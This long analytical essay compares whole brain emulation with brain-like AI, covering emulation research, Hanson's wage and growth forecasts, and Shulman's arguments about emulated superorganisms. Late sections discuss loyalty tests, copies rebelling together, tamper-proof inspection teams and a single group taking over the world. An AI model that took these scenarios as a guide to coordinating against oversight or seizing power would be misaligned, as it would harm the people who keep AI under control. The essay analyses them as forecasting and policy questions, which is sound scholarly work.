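Suppose a faithful copy requires 20 discoveries, and neuroscientists have an independent 80% chance of making each one by 2045. Their chance of making all 20 is about 1%. If brain-like AI requires any ten of the 20, their chance of making enough is over 99.9%. But if it requires ten particular ones, the chance is only 11%. The argument therefore depends on how easily engineers can replace a missing discovery with something else.

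Engineers have sometimes built useful machines from a partial understanding of the brain. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima designed an image-recognising network based on David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's findings about cells in the visual cortex of cats. Later engineers kept the layered arrangement and trained such networks with a method that brains probably don't use. These networks can recognise images, but that is far short of having a mind.

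In KatjaGrace's summary of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), an AI that borrows only a few key insights from the brain might be very unlike a human. An attempt at emulation might also produce a mind that can do some human tasks but is otherwise alien. An emulation project could easily turn into a brain-like AI project. A firm that needed 20 discoveries to emulate a brain but ran short of money after 15 would probably try to sell what it had.

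### Maps without principles

A defender of Hanson can reply that neuroscientists are learning to map brains much faster than they are learning how brains work. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the original roundworm map to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Biologists now have complete maps of adult fruit fly brains, but they still can't reliably infer what a circuit does from its wiring. If this continues, technicians could map a human brain before anyone understands how it works. The porting argument implies that they could then copy it if they also had good models of its cells.

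However, a wiring map leaves out much of the information needed to copy a brain. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment on roundworms in which researchers activated individual neurons with light and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses.

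McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, asked people who work on preserving the dead for possible revival whether long-term memories consist mainly of neuronal connections and synaptic strengths rather than molecular details. Of the 21 who gave a standard answer, 17 agreed. These practitioners have a stake in the answer. Even if they are right about where memories are stored, researchers would still need to learn how to run them on a computer.

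In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, Steven Byrnes doubts that anyone will upload a person without understanding the brain first. If he is right, developers will have to write something like the readable source code he describes, with one person's experience kept in separate tables, before they can upload anyone. They could then run the code with the tables empty and raise the result as they would a child. This would be brain-like AI, and it would not need a scan of any particular person.

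Scanning a human brain could add years to the wait for a copy. A 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, estimates that scanning one in a year would take about 16,000 fast optical microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers. Manufacturers have never made that many microscopes of this kind.

### What models of real brains can do

Existing models of animal brains provide some evidence on whether maps and cell models are enough. Zanichelli and colleagues review many of these models. Those of the roundworm include a detailed simulation called BAAIWorm and a set of statistical models by Simeon and colleagues. Those of zebrafish larvae include a model of eye-movement circuits by Vishwanathan and colleagues, and a model, trained on the 2025 dataset ZAPBench, that predicts video of activity across the brain. Those of the adult fruit fly include a model of vision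 by Lappalainen and colleagues and a model of the whole brain by Shiu and colleagues.

| Model | Neurons | What researchers measured | What they fitted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAAIWorm | 136 of the worm's 300 | Wiring, cell shapes, ion channels, electrical recordings from five neurons | Properties of the synapses | Zigzags towards an attractive chemical |
| Simeon's worm models | No fixed set, since they use recordings from 284 worms | Neural activity | All parameters | Predict activity up to about 20 seconds ahead |
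| Vishwanathan's fish model | About 3,000 of 100,000 | Wiring of part of one brainstem | Very little, since synapse counts set the connection strengths | Predicts how strongly each group of neurons responds to eye position |
| ZAPBench video model | About 70,000 | Two hours of activity in one fish | All parameters | Predicts the next moment better than later ones |
| Lappalainen's fly model | About 45,000 | Wiring of the visual system, likely neurotransmitters | Properties of each cell type and connection type | Reproduces known responses to motion |
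| Shiu's fly model | About 127,400 | Wiring of the whole brain, likely neurotransmitters | One number | 91% of 164 predictions correct |

Shiu's model is the best evidence here for Hanson's view. Its neurons are very simple and stay silent until something stimulates them. The strength of each connection is the number of synapses multiplied by one constant used for the whole brain. The team chose that constant so that strong stimulation of the sugar-sensing neurons drove a feeding neuron at about 80% of its maximum rate. They then used the model to predict which other neurons would respond, and whether silencing or activating particular neurons would stop or start feeding and grooming. Crude cell models and a good map of the connections gave mostly correct predictions without a theory of how the fly decides to eat. But the tests covered only two well-studied circuits, and the model leaves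 out most of the chemical signals that adjust how neurons respond.

BAAIWorm models each cell in far more detail. Its makers divided every neuron into compartments, gave them 14 types of ion channel, and connected the network to a simulated body with 96 muscles. What the body senses feeds back into the network. They tuned the synapses to make the network's activity resemble recordings from real worms. Even after this tuning, the match was rough. The mean squared error in the correlations between neurons was 0.076, or a typical error of about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1.

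The purely statistical models, which use no cell physics or wiring, need a great deal of data. Simeon and colleagues found that doubling the training data cut the prediction error of their best-scaling model by a factor of about 1.57. At that rate, predicting two minutes of a worm's activity would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. Training the ZAPBench model first on data from two other fish didn't improve its predictions for the fish being studied.

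Work on mammals is much less advanced. The largest dense map of mouse brain covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, or 0.2% of the brain, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses detected by software. Proofreaders have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. In a similar volume of human cortex, they have fully checked 104 neurons. Researchers have simulated networks as large as a human brain, and *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* cites one from 2024 with 86 billion simplified neurons, which ran on 14,000 graphics processors at about 1/120 of real speed. That simulation was a test of hardware, since nobody has the wiring of a whole human brain.

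BAAIWorm cannot learn, because its synapses stay fixed while it runs. According to the memo, most other demonstrations share this limitation, and the critical uncertainty is the rules by which synapses change over hours and days. These rules are hard to observe because the microscopes that resolve synapses in enough detail destroy the tissue, so researchers can't look at the same synapse again the next day. The memo's author expects that an emulation with slightly wrong rules would be a recognisable person with altered learning, emotions and personality, much as long-term use of a drug might alter them.

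This gives brain-like AI a considerable advantage. Its designers can use any learning method that works, including those that already train artificial networks. The developers emulating the lawyer have to find the learning rules her brain uses, or the emulation may gradually become a different person.

### Measured and fitted parameters

Researchers measure some of a model's parameters and use a computer to find the others by trial and error. The second method can reproduce the right behaviour with the wrong parameters. Suppose two synapses on the same neuron always carry the same signal during a recording. The neuron's response depends only on their combined strength, say 10, so a model with strengths of 9 and 1 fits the recording as well as one with 5 and 5. If a drug then silences the first synapse, the response falls to 1 in the first model but only to 5 in the second. Zanichelli and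 colleagues warn that, for this reason, passive recordings often can't determine the parameters, and they call for experiments that deliberately disturb neurons.

The developers emulating the lawyer's brain would have a similar problem. A scan could show how her neurons connect, but nobody could have recorded the activity of all of them while she was alive. The developers would have to take many parameters from other people's tissue or from animals, then adjust the rest until the whole brain worked.

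Whether they are still trying to copy her depends on what they adjust it towards. If they try to match whatever recordings exist of her brain, they are still trying to copy her, even if they do it badly. If they adjust it until it drafts contracts well, they are using her wiring as the starting point for an engineered worker. Lappalainen's team did something like the second with the fly. They filled in what the wiring left out by training the model to detect motion in film clips, without showing it any recordings of neural activity. Its cells came to respond much as the corresponding cells in real flies do. The wiring mattered too, since the model did badly when the team removed the correct connections.

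If a human emulation needed a lot of this training, it might already be partly designed by the time it first worked. The lawyer's developers would have altered her unintentionally, by rewarding good drafting because it was easier to measure than resemblance to her. Close friends might notice the difference before her employer did.

Today's models don't copy individuals. Zanichelli and colleagues report that up to 40% or 50% of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same sex and age, and modellers often combine the wiring of one animal with recordings from others. BAAIWorm therefore behaves somewhat like a worm without copying any particular worm. It is an early step towards what the roadmap calls a species-generic emulation. Generic models could keep improving for a long time before anyone can model a particular individual.

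### What experts expected in 2025

For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025 about "digital minds", which they defined as computer systems capable of subjective experience. The participants included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 experts on AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The other four claimed no specific expertise. Caviola and Saad recruited participants largely through research groups and professional contacts, and they say the sample probably contains too many people who find digital minds plausible or important.

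Participants thought brain simulations were the most likely kind of system to be capable of experience in principle, with a median probability of 88%, compared with 70% for machine learning systems. But when Caviola and Saad asked which kind of digital mind would come first, the median was 50% for machine learning and 15% for brain simulations. It was 10% for other systems, such as neuromorphic or quantum computers, and 20% for the possibility that nobody ever creates a digital mind. Based on the average answers, brain simulations received about 23% of the total probability that participants gave to any digital mind being created.

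In their written comments, participants mentioned the heavy investment in machine learning and the disappointing record of large brain simulation projects, including part of Europe's Human Brain Project. Several expected emulations to come only after artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined in the survey as AI that matches or outperforms humans at almost all economically valuable tasks. One participant suggested that emulations could come before AGI only if the world coordinated to stop machine learning from producing AGI. Another comment was that AI might speed up the arrival of emulations.

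These participants might put the chance of emulations arriving before AGI well below 15%. The 15% figure is about which kind of digital mind comes first, and someone who thinks machine learning systems will never be conscious might expect the first digital mind to be an emulation even if AI had already been doing most human jobs for 50 years.

The survey also offers little support for the idea that brain-like AI will come first. Participants gave the category containing neuromorphic systems a lower chance than brain simulations, and they mostly expected ordinary machine learning, which borrows only loosely from brains, to come before both. In an older survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, respondents disagreed strongly about whether emulation would help produce human-level machine intelligence. According to KatjaGrace, 46% of participants at AGI conferences named whole-brain emulation among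 the approaches that might contribute most, compared with none of the respondents from a list of the 100 most cited AI researchers.

### Hanson's premise in 2026

Hanson's forecast assumes that AI will be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrive. In *The Age of Em* he described asking experienced AI researchers how far their own subfields had come in 20 years. They typically answered 5% to 10% of the way, a rate that would put human-level AI centuries in the future. Later progress in AI has weakened this assumption. Language models now do the skilled work on legacy software that Fowler described in 2026 much more cheaply than people did, and *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts the price of a 2,000-word memo from a leading model at a few cents. The same paper forecasts AGI within 20 years and probably within 5 to 10. Emulation is moving much more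 slowly. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Maximilian Schons optimistically suggests the late 2040s for the first human brain emulation, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, and thinks he could be wrong by 20 to 50 years. The 2026 memo adds that this first model would probably be a generic brain with fixed synapses. There is no agreed measure of "halfway", but AI has already passed it in drafting and programming on any reasonable measure. For Hanson's order of events to hold in general, AI would have to stall for decades while emulation advanced much faster than the people working on it expect.

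### If AI builds the first emulations

If AGI comes first, AI systems could do most of the research needed for emulations. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that learning the rules that neurons follow would take 3 to 12 months, because each batch of laboratory-grown neurons needs one to three months to mature. Testing the method on mice would take another 2 to 4 months, and scanning a human brain 2 to 4 more. These steps mostly have to happen in sequence, so the total is 7 to 20 months. The memo gives a best case of about 6 months but describes more than a year as more realistic. An AI could analyse the images almost immediately, but preparing the tissue chemically would still take several weeks. The scan would also have to work the first time, since the process destroys the brain.

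AI researchers might also shorten the period in which nobody understands the copies. In the last section's model, fast research on redesign began only once emulated neuroscientists could do it. AI researchers could start earlier, using the experiments on neurons and the emulated mice. But they would not necessarily understand the whole brain first. The experiments in the memo record how a neuron of a given type and state changes after given inputs, which is the kind of knowledge the porting argument requires.

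The first emulations would also be much slower than Hanson's. The memo estimates that running one would take 10,000 to 40,000 H100 chips, which are AI processors, and cost roughly $40,000 an hour in the middle of that range. The emulation could run at up to about five times human speed. At that speed, the emulated lawyer would experience five years in a calendar year instead of a thousand. If designed emulations followed two years after the first copies, those copies would have experienced only ten years by then.

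The first round of testing in the earlier example took 16 million subjective hours. At these prices, it would cost about $640 billion at human speed, or $128 billion at five times that speed. A firm would need a much cheaper emulation before it could search for small improvements by trial and error.

The memo's estimates are based on existing chips and were made with a lot of help from Claude, an AI model. They could be far too high if AI systems designed better hardware, or too low if an emulation needs more biological detail. The memo also discusses distillation, in which developers train a smaller network to imitate the emulation with less computation. It cites Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that 10^15 operations a second might be enough for the brain's cognitive work, which is 300 to 1,000 times lower than the memo's estimate for even an efficient emulation.

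But distillation would bring back the problem of fitted parameters. The author thinks a network could probably learn how the lawyer would respond over the next few seconds. To learn how her beliefs and memories change over years, it might need examples from an emulation that had run for years. A distilled lawyer might behave like the original for an afternoon but later develop differently. By Sandberg and Bostrom's definition, she would be a simulation of the lawyer rather than an emulation.

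Employers would have less reason to pay for either version if AI already drafted contracts better and more cheaply, as predicted in the memo. Some people might still want copies of trusted humans to help oversee AI, and others would want to be copied in order to survive. The practitioners surveyed by McKenzie and colleagues thought emulation was the revival method most likely to be developed first for people preserved with today's techniques, though they disagreed about whether it would really bring anyone back.

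A customer who pays to survive as an emulation wants different things than an employer does. She cares whether the emulation keeps her memories and loves the same people, and she would not accept a change that made her write faster but damaged those memories or attachments. If AI had taken over the work, the first emulations might therefore stay closer to the people scanned than they would in an economy that depended on emulations' labour. Some customers would still ask for changes, such as a better memory or less anxiety, and the AI systems that built the emulations might be able to make them.

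## How the answer changes wages and growth

Emulations can affect wages only if firms want to hire them, and the first ones would be far too expensive. The 2026 memo estimated a cost of $40,000 an hour, so nobody would copy a lawyer who bills $400 an hour until that cost fell a hundredfold. Other AI might take her job before then. But if emulations become cheap while human minds are still worth paying for, as Hanson assumes, wages and growth would depend a good deal on whether the emulated workers remain copies of human brains.

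### Why copies earn little more than their hardware costs

In his 1994 essay, Hanson imagined someone offering to pay for a second copy of the contract lawyer. The new copy would start without savings and might have to repay a loan for its computer. Hanson thought the lawyer could reasonably agree if she expected the copy to find life worth living on the income left after any repayments. The same reasoning applies to every later copy. Each one adds to the supply of contract lawyers and lowers the fee, so copying stops only when the fee falls to the lowest income she considers worthwhile.

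Wages fall even if other lawyers refuse to be copied on those terms, because a few willing ones are enough, provided they don't conspire to keep the fee up. Wages also fall before long in trades where no emulation is trained, because a copy could borrow the money to learn the trade.

Hardware costs set a lower limit on what emulations charge. Suppose the computer, power and cooling cost 1.00 per subjective hour, and a copy of a lawyer works 12 hours of each subjective day. She must charge 2.00 per working hour to cover the whole day. A temporary copy that works without rest until it ends needs little more than 1.00. Fees could approach these levels quickly. If clients spend the same total on contracts whatever the price, the number of lawyers must grow a hundredfold for the hourly fee to fall from 200 to 2. If factories doubled the number of emulations every month, they would supply that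 many in seven months.

Hanson estimates that almost all wages will be within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities by the time firms have scanned 1,000 people and found 1,000 useful tweaks. In the example above, sleep and leisure account for a factor of two, and some of the rest might repay the cost of training. Most of the extra pay for talent disappears. In a passage that Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson says that lawyers cost more than janitors today, which leads firms to hire fewer of them. Once the best lawyer is as easy to copy as any janitor, both earn about the same, and firms hire more lawyers and fewer janitors.

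### Why a few clans would do most of the work

Firms can fill every post with copies of the best lawyer, so a small difference in ability that now means slightly higher pay would decide who gets any work. If her copies draft 5% more contracts than the next-best lawyer's copies on the same hardware, they can charge slightly less per contract than their rivals' costs and still make a profit.

One clan would still not win every job, because different jobs need different abilities. In 1994 Hanson also thought copies of one person might lack the diversity of thought that creative trades need, although a large standardised workforce could more easily build a reputation for contract law. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* puts the possible size of a clan at billions or even trillions. Hanson expects the leading clans to know one another well and to discriminate against rarer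 ones, which would make it harder for newcomers to compete. In *Variations*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, he predicts that the top few clans will slowly gain a larger share of jobs and capital, partly because firms learn which clan is best at which job.

Scanning more people would bring smaller and smaller gains. If output has a standard deviation of 20%, as in the earlier example, the best of 1,000 people chosen at random would produce about 65% more than the average worker. The best of a million would produce 97% more, and the best of everyone alive about 127% more. The best worker found by scanning everyone would thus produce less than 40% more than the best of the first 1,000. A clan could lose its work only to copies of a more productive human, and the gains would stop once the most productive person alive had been scanned.

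### Why the economy would double so quickly

A firm that doubles its machines today soon runs short of people to operate them, and raising new workers takes about 20 years. A writer for the Niskanen Center says that human-level AI "closes the loop" of economic growth, because machines can then also supply the labour. Factories that make emulation hardware would have the same effect. The economy could grow as fast as factories could reproduce themselves and everything they use, including workers.

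In a passage that Caplan reproduces on Econlib, Hanson used 3D printers to estimate how fast manufacturing could reproduce itself. Some printers can make about half of their own components in three days. If the other half took equally long, a printer could reproduce itself in about a week, and if it took ten times as long, in five weeks. Hanson concluded that present manufacturing could reproduce itself within a few weeks to a few months. He based his doubling time of one month on this estimate and the pattern of past growth.

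The historical pattern fits that choice less well than Hanson suggests. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he says that past transitions made growth 60 to 250 times faster, and that another would cut the doubling time to between a week and a month. But dividing a 15-year doubling time by 60 gives three months, and dividing it by 250 gives about three weeks, so a month is near the fast end of the range.

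Fast minds alone do not produce this growth, and Hanson lists the belief that they would as a myth. Hardware costs rise in proportion to speed, so a faster lawyer does no more work for the money. The printer also takes just as long to make its parts when its operator thinks faster. But growth could speed up without minds cleverer than ours. Hanson writes in IEEE Spectrum that making and retiring machine workers as needed could by itself double or quadruple growth rates. He expects the falling price of computers to add more, and wider use of computers to make them improve even faster.

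Even so, a printer is weak evidence about an economy, because it doesn't make its own plastic, power station or building. In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, made a fuller test using government tables that record what each of 398 American industries buys from the others. He added the equipment each industry needs and calculated how fast a fully automated economy could grow with present production methods if it reinvested everything. With plants running around the clock, and with allowances for poorer ores, costlier energy and construction time, the economy would double in about 1.2 years. If people also consumed part of the output, doubling would take a little over two years.

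Quick profits don't guarantee quick growth. Binder estimates that a humanoid robot costing $30,000 would earn back its price in about six weeks, close to Hanson's doubling time. But its owner could not use those earnings to build new factories any faster than other industries could supply steel, machinery and buildings. Hanson might still be right if production methods changed a great deal, and he expects firms to use less durable equipment. With present methods, a year is a much better estimate of the doubling time than a month. The economy would still grow about 15 times as fast as the world economy does now.

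### A growth model with machine workers

Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* uses a standard economic model with deliberately conservative numbers. Output depends on labour, ordinary computers and other capital. Machines that can replace people, including emulations, count as labour. While these machines are expensive, humans do all the work, and their wages rise with output. Once a human's wage would more than repay the cost of a machine worker, investors start building them, and from then on wages fall with the price of computers.

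In Hanson's example, 1% more labour raises output by 0.25%, 1% more ordinary computers raises it by 0.02%, and 1% more of other capital raises it by 0.5%. The human population grows by 1.5% a year and general technology improves by 1%. Computer prices halve every two years, which is a continuous fall of 34.7% a year. Annual growth before and after the arrival of machine workers is then

before: (1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 34.7%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3%

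after: (1% + 0.27 × 34.7%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45%

The expressions before the division signs add up the sources of growth. Dividing by a number below one enlarges the total to account for the extra investment that growth brings. When machines take over labour, labour's weight of 0.25 applies to computers, which rapidly get cheaper, instead of to the human population, which grows slowly. Output then doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. Wages halve every two years, and the number of machine workers doubles about every ten months.

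The change could come quickly. Hanson gives an example, using a version of the model with many kinds of job, in which the share done by machines rises from a quarter to three-quarters in four years. In IEEE Spectrum he compares machines taking over jobs to a rising sea covering land. Emulations have much the same relative abilities as humans, so a small further fall in their cost could let them take over many jobs at once.

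The predicted fall in wages is more reliable than the predicted growth rate. When Hanson lets technology improve with experience instead of at a fixed pace, lowering the weight of human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24, the model no longer has a steady growth rate. Nobody knows these numbers precisely, so small errors could change the growth forecast enormously. The fall in wages requires only that machines can do almost any job and keep getting cheaper.

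### When a redesigned mind costs less

Suppose an unaltered copy costs 1.00 per hour of work and a redesigned mind costs 0.80 for the same work. While the wage stays at 1.00, a firm that runs the redesigned mind makes 0.20 an hour. More firms run it until the wage falls to 0.80, and the unaltered lawyer then loses 0.20 for every hour she works. If one firm owned the design, it could keep the fee just under 1.00 and make almost 0.20 an hour, but she would still be out of work.

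Cheaper computers won't make her competitive, because they reduce both costs in proportion. If hardware prices halve, she costs 0.50 and her rival 0.40. She may not earn enough to pay for her hardware, even though the principle of comparative advantage implies that the less productive party to a trade still has something worth selling. The hardware's owner could run the redesigned mind on it instead. She could accept the redesign, though then she might no longer be the person who was scanned. Otherwise she would have to live on savings, probably at a much lower speed.

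Biological humans would have lost their jobs earlier for the same reason, since food and housing would cost far more than an emulation's computer. Copied people would lose their jobs next, probably first in the large, standard occupations where research on better minds pays best.

Some customers might insist on dealing with an unaltered person. Hanson considers a similar preference for biological humans. If humans keep jobs with a weight of 0.05 out of labour's 0.25, output doubles every 27 months rather than every 18, and their wages rise with the economy because their number is limited. A preference for unaltered copies could keep those copies employed, but their wage would stay near 1.00 because anyone could make more of them.

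Redesign would also change where growth comes from. Copying raises output mainly by adding workers, and each one needs more hardware. Choosing better people to copy helps, but by less than 40% after the first 1,000 scans. Two redesigns that each cut the computing needed by 20% would let the same computers do 56% more work, and ten would let them do more than nine times as much. Nobody knows how many such savings exist, but they don't have to stop at the limits of human variation.

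We can add redesign to Hanson's model by assuming that redesign reduces the hardware each worker needs. A single 20% saving would eventually raise output by about 27%, after which growth would return to 45%. A 20% saving every year would keep growth at about 69%, so output would double every 12 months. The wage for a given amount of work would halve every 15 months instead of every two years.

How much redesign would speed up growth depends on the share of the economy's equipment used to run minds. Binder finds that if AI workers cost what he expects, making all their computers and robots free would shorten the economy's doubling time only from 0.88 to 0.81 years. If they cost ten times as much, the same change would shorten it from 1.5 to 0.81 years. Early emulations would probably be more expensive still, so redesign would speed up growth most while minds were a large part of the cost of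 equipment. Later, mines, factories and building sites would limit growth more than the cost of running minds.

### Who gains, and what remains predictable

| Outcome | Emulations remain copies | Designed minds take over |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | Fall to within about four times the cost of hardware | Fall with each cheaper design, to less than an unaltered copy needs |
| Growth | Output doubles monthly by Hanson's estimate, or about yearly by Binder's, mainly through more workers and equipment | Faster for as long as designers keep finding savings |
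| Who owns the gains | Owners of hardware, land, energy and shares | The same owners and, for a time, whoever controls the best designs |
| Knowledge of human behaviour | Remains a guide to workers throughout | Remains a guide to workers only until most of them are designed |

Hanson expects wages to make up a larger share of world income than they do now, even though each worker's wage would be low. But emulations would spend most of that income on hardware and its upkeep, so the money would go to the owners of computers, power stations and land. When an Econlib reader asked what such an economy would produce, Hanson answered that it would mostly produce what emulations need to subsist, such as computers, energy and cooling. Much of the growth would therefore be in goods and services that sustain a growing population of workers.

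Biological humans would own nearly everything at the start. In 1994 Hanson argued that most could become richer without working if they spread their investments widely enough, including shares in firms that lend to emulations. Shares worth $10,000 that kept pace with the economy would be worth about $41 million after a year if the economy doubled every month, and $20,000 if it doubled once a year. A person who owned nothing but her ability to work would have no investments to grow. In *What the Future Holds*, Caplan says he and Hanson nearly agree that humans will consume well above subsistence while far more numerous machines earn only enough to subsist, a prediction that assumes humans keep their property.

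If designed minds took over, copied people would also depend on investments, but most would have had little chance to make any. A clan that sold its work early, while fees were high, might own a great deal, but a lawyer whose clan began after wages had fallen would have spent nearly all her income on hardware.

The wage argument would still hold if emulations were redesigned, because it needs only enough capable workers who will accept low pay, and a designer could make a mind that accepts any pay at all. It could fail, however, if one of Shulman's superorganisms limited its own numbers to keep its fees high. Forecasts about marriage, loyalty or resentment depend more on human psychology, so they would become unreliable after much less redesign.

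### Whether governments would permit it

Hanson usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation, partly to keep his forecast simple. On Econlib, Caplan objects that even ordinary rules such as zoning could prevent the economy from doubling every month, and that shortages of key resources would slow growth further. He would be amazed if emulations even doubled the world's annual growth rate. In a later exchange on Econlib, Hanson replied that the same reasoning would have ruled out the jump from farming to industry. He added that a city or nation that removed the obstacles might quickly dominate the world. Caplan answered that monthly doubling requires overcoming an accelerating series of bottlenecks, not just a few.

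In Binder's model, output would double in about 17 months instead of 11 if every new structure tied up its capital for two years. So growth could be many times today's rate despite slow building. But an economy that doubled every month would have to grow nearly 17 million-fold before one such building was finished. Caplan is probably right that the economy would not double every month, but if machines can do all the work, he is probably wrong that the growth rate would not even double.

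Governments might ban copying altogether, but Hanson thinks the global coordination this requires would be hard to manage. In 1994 he also warned that delay could increase inequality, because computers would keep getting cheaper and the first few people scanned could then fill almost every job before anyone else was scanned. In Forethought's podcast interview *How fast is post AGI growth*, Binder argues that competition makes it hard for countries to limit growth. If a country with a tenth of world output doubled its output every year while the rest of the world grew by 4% a year, it would overtake all other countries combined in about three and a half years.

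However, a country that small would import much of its machinery and many of its chips. If the large economies refused to sell to it, it would have to build those industries before it could grow at close to Binder's rate. An agreement among a few large countries might therefore delay the change by years, though each would have to give up the profits it could make by breaking it.

A minimum wage of 3.00 an hour would pay the copied lawyer well while she had a job, but firms would prefer to pay the same wage to a redesigned mind that did more in the hour. Taxes could protect her better. Rather than ban uploads and copies, Hanson preferred to tax them and give the proceeds to people who lost out, although he admitted that, if each copy counts as a person, this would tax the poor to pay the relatively rich. A tax of 0.20 an hour on redesigned minds alone would let the lawyer compete again, but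 if a design costing 0.64 appeared, the tax would have to rise to 0.36. Inspectors would also have to decide when a tweaked copy had become a designed mind. A 25% tax on all hardware would avoid that problem, but it would add 0.25 to the lawyer's costs and only 0.20 to her rival's.

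## How the answer changes who holds power and which values survive

A government that wanted to tax or ban redesigned minds could use emulations to enforce its rules. Shulman argues that an army or police force of copies could be more loyal than any human one, and that competition among such groups could end with one authority ruling the world. Unaltered copies could do much of this, but whether human values survive would depend much more on redesign.

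### How copies could become a superorganism

A ruler could stage temptations to test whether the lawyer would betray him, then employ fresh copies that start with the same motives. A copy that works for a day and then ends has little time to change her mind. Shulman thinks a ruler could fill an army and civil service this way, with billions of copies of one tested person.

The scheme works best if the copies form a superorganism and accept deletion for its sake. Shulman thinks some people already have suitable beliefs, such as the philosopher Derek Parfit's view that what matters is psychological continuity, not personal identity. He cites a 2009 survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought she dies. Shulman concedes that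 this question is about a person's successor, not a copy living alongside her. Other people might accept deletion for a cause. A soldier who would die once for her country might do so a hundred million times if other copies could carry on her projects.

Even a selfish founder would have reason to encourage such loyalty. If she cares equally about two copies of herself, she will want them to care equally about each other, and she can train them to do so before they separate.

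Competition would then favour these groups. When wages barely cover the cost of hardware, a clan that gets more work from the same machines can outbid the rest. A country could ban superorganisms, but one that allowed them might grow so much faster that it could disarm the countries with bans, or those countries might drop their bans to keep up.

Shulman illustrates the military danger with two powers that have weapons of mass destruction. Whichever strikes first destroys the other completely, but retaliation kills 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. If those inhabitants care mainly about themselves, a 90% chance of death is a good reason not to attack. But members of a superorganism end and restart every day anyway, and they could use the spoils of war to build new hardware and fill it with new copies.

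The attacker would still be weak for a while. Growing from 10% back to 100% takes 3.3 doublings, which is less than four months if hardware doubles monthly but more than three years if it doubles yearly. If there were a third power, it would have an excellent opportunity to attack during that time. Self-concerned emulations might also fear the war less than Shulman supposes, since many would have backups. But someone has to pay to run a backup, and an emulation who earned only enough for her hardware would have left little money.

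### How superorganisms could form a world government

Bostrom uses "singleton" to mean a single authority with effective control over the whole world. A superorganism might become one by conquest, but Shulman also describes a peaceful route.

Suppose two countries want to stop each other from developing a dangerous technology, and a different clan runs each government. Copies from both clans form joint inspection teams, which run inside an open-source program that protects them from tampering. Any one member can raise the alarm, but only in public messages too short to hide a code. The teams regularly return to a saved state, so they forget what they have seen. A country could let such a team look at everything without giving its rival useful military secrets. More countries could join until the inspections covered the world.

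Inspectors like these could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny, and Shulman imagines there being enough of them to assign one to every other resident. He concludes that superorganisms make it more likely that a group with objectionable values will take over the world, but less likely that competition will continue uncontrolled.

Loyalty tests would not make such a force perfectly safe. If 10,000 copies each face a different temptation and none gives in, the true rate of disloyalty is probably below 0.03%. In a force of a billion copies, that could still mean 300,000 traitors. Copies are also more likely than human officers to rebel together, because an argument that persuades one copy of the lawyer will probably persuade every copy that hears it.

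### Hanson's reply

Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that sharing values is harder than Shulman thinks and achieves less. He points out that values are well integrated within one brain or a small team, but much less so across a species or nation, even though coordination would bring huge gains there too. He doubts that anyone can easily separate values from the rest of a mind, and suspects that Shulman pictures them as a small file that every part of a large system could share with almost no effort. If copies adapt to different circumstances, their values may change, and finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of work. Even people with identical values can coordinate badly.

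The historical pattern is weaker evidence about emulations because no nation has ever been able to restore its citizens to an earlier saved state. Hanson objects that a clan that restarts its copies loses what they have learned. If the clan lets them specialise instead, it may have no easy way to merge a tax lawyer, a surgeon and a general into one mind. A single mind chosen for its average performance may do each job worse than a specialist.

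But instead of merging its specialists, a clan could save each one when her training ends, test her, and start all later copies from that state. Suppose it trains specialists for 1,000 trades, spends ten subjective years on each, and gives each one 10,000 one-hour loyalty tests. The tests add about 1,100 subjective years, or 11%, to the training time. If a million copies then work in each trade, the training and testing time per copy is negligible. In a trade that employs ten copies and needs a year of retraining every year, training and testing would take two subjective years for every ten years of work. Hanson's objection is therefore stronger for small, changeable trades than for soldiers and police, whose work is large-scale and fairly standard.

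Hanson also argues that humans have already evolved to fit into loyal teams, so making them more loyal might weaken other traits, such as mental agility. This is a reasonable worry about editing or intensive training, but it applies less to a ruler who instead looks for an unusually loyal person, although that person may not be the best general.

Hanson's main alternative is property, contracts and trade. An emulation can agree to the terms of her life before it starts, including that it will end when she can no longer pay for it. Farmers have long faced starvation if their land did not feed them, and more efficient farmers often displaced them, though neither group was devoted to the other. Emulations would also need property rights to protect them from robbery or enslavement by other clans. Once a legal system exists for that purpose, he thinks applying it within a clan would take little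 extra effort.

A reviewer for Reason doubts that copies would accept deletion calmly and sees deletion as a huge potential source of conflict, but adds that a copy with only enough computing time for her task would have little chance to plan a rebellion. Whoever controls the hardware can stop her whether she agrees or not.

Contracts and control of hardware could thus give a law firm most of the benefits of short-lived copies. They are less useful in war, because no court can enforce a contract between two armed powers. A ruler also can't rely on a contract with the soldiers who would have to enforce it. Hanson concedes that workers copied from one trained emulation would coordinate a bit better, but he sees no reason to expect much more coordination on larger scales. But an army might be such a group of workers, and a bit more loyalty there could matter a great deal.

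### Which steps need redesign

Unaltered copies could take most of the steps to a superorganism, as the table shows.

| Step | With unaltered copies | With designed minds |
|---|---|---|
| Members accept deletion | Possible, if the founders choose people who already would | Possible even in people who would otherwise refuse |
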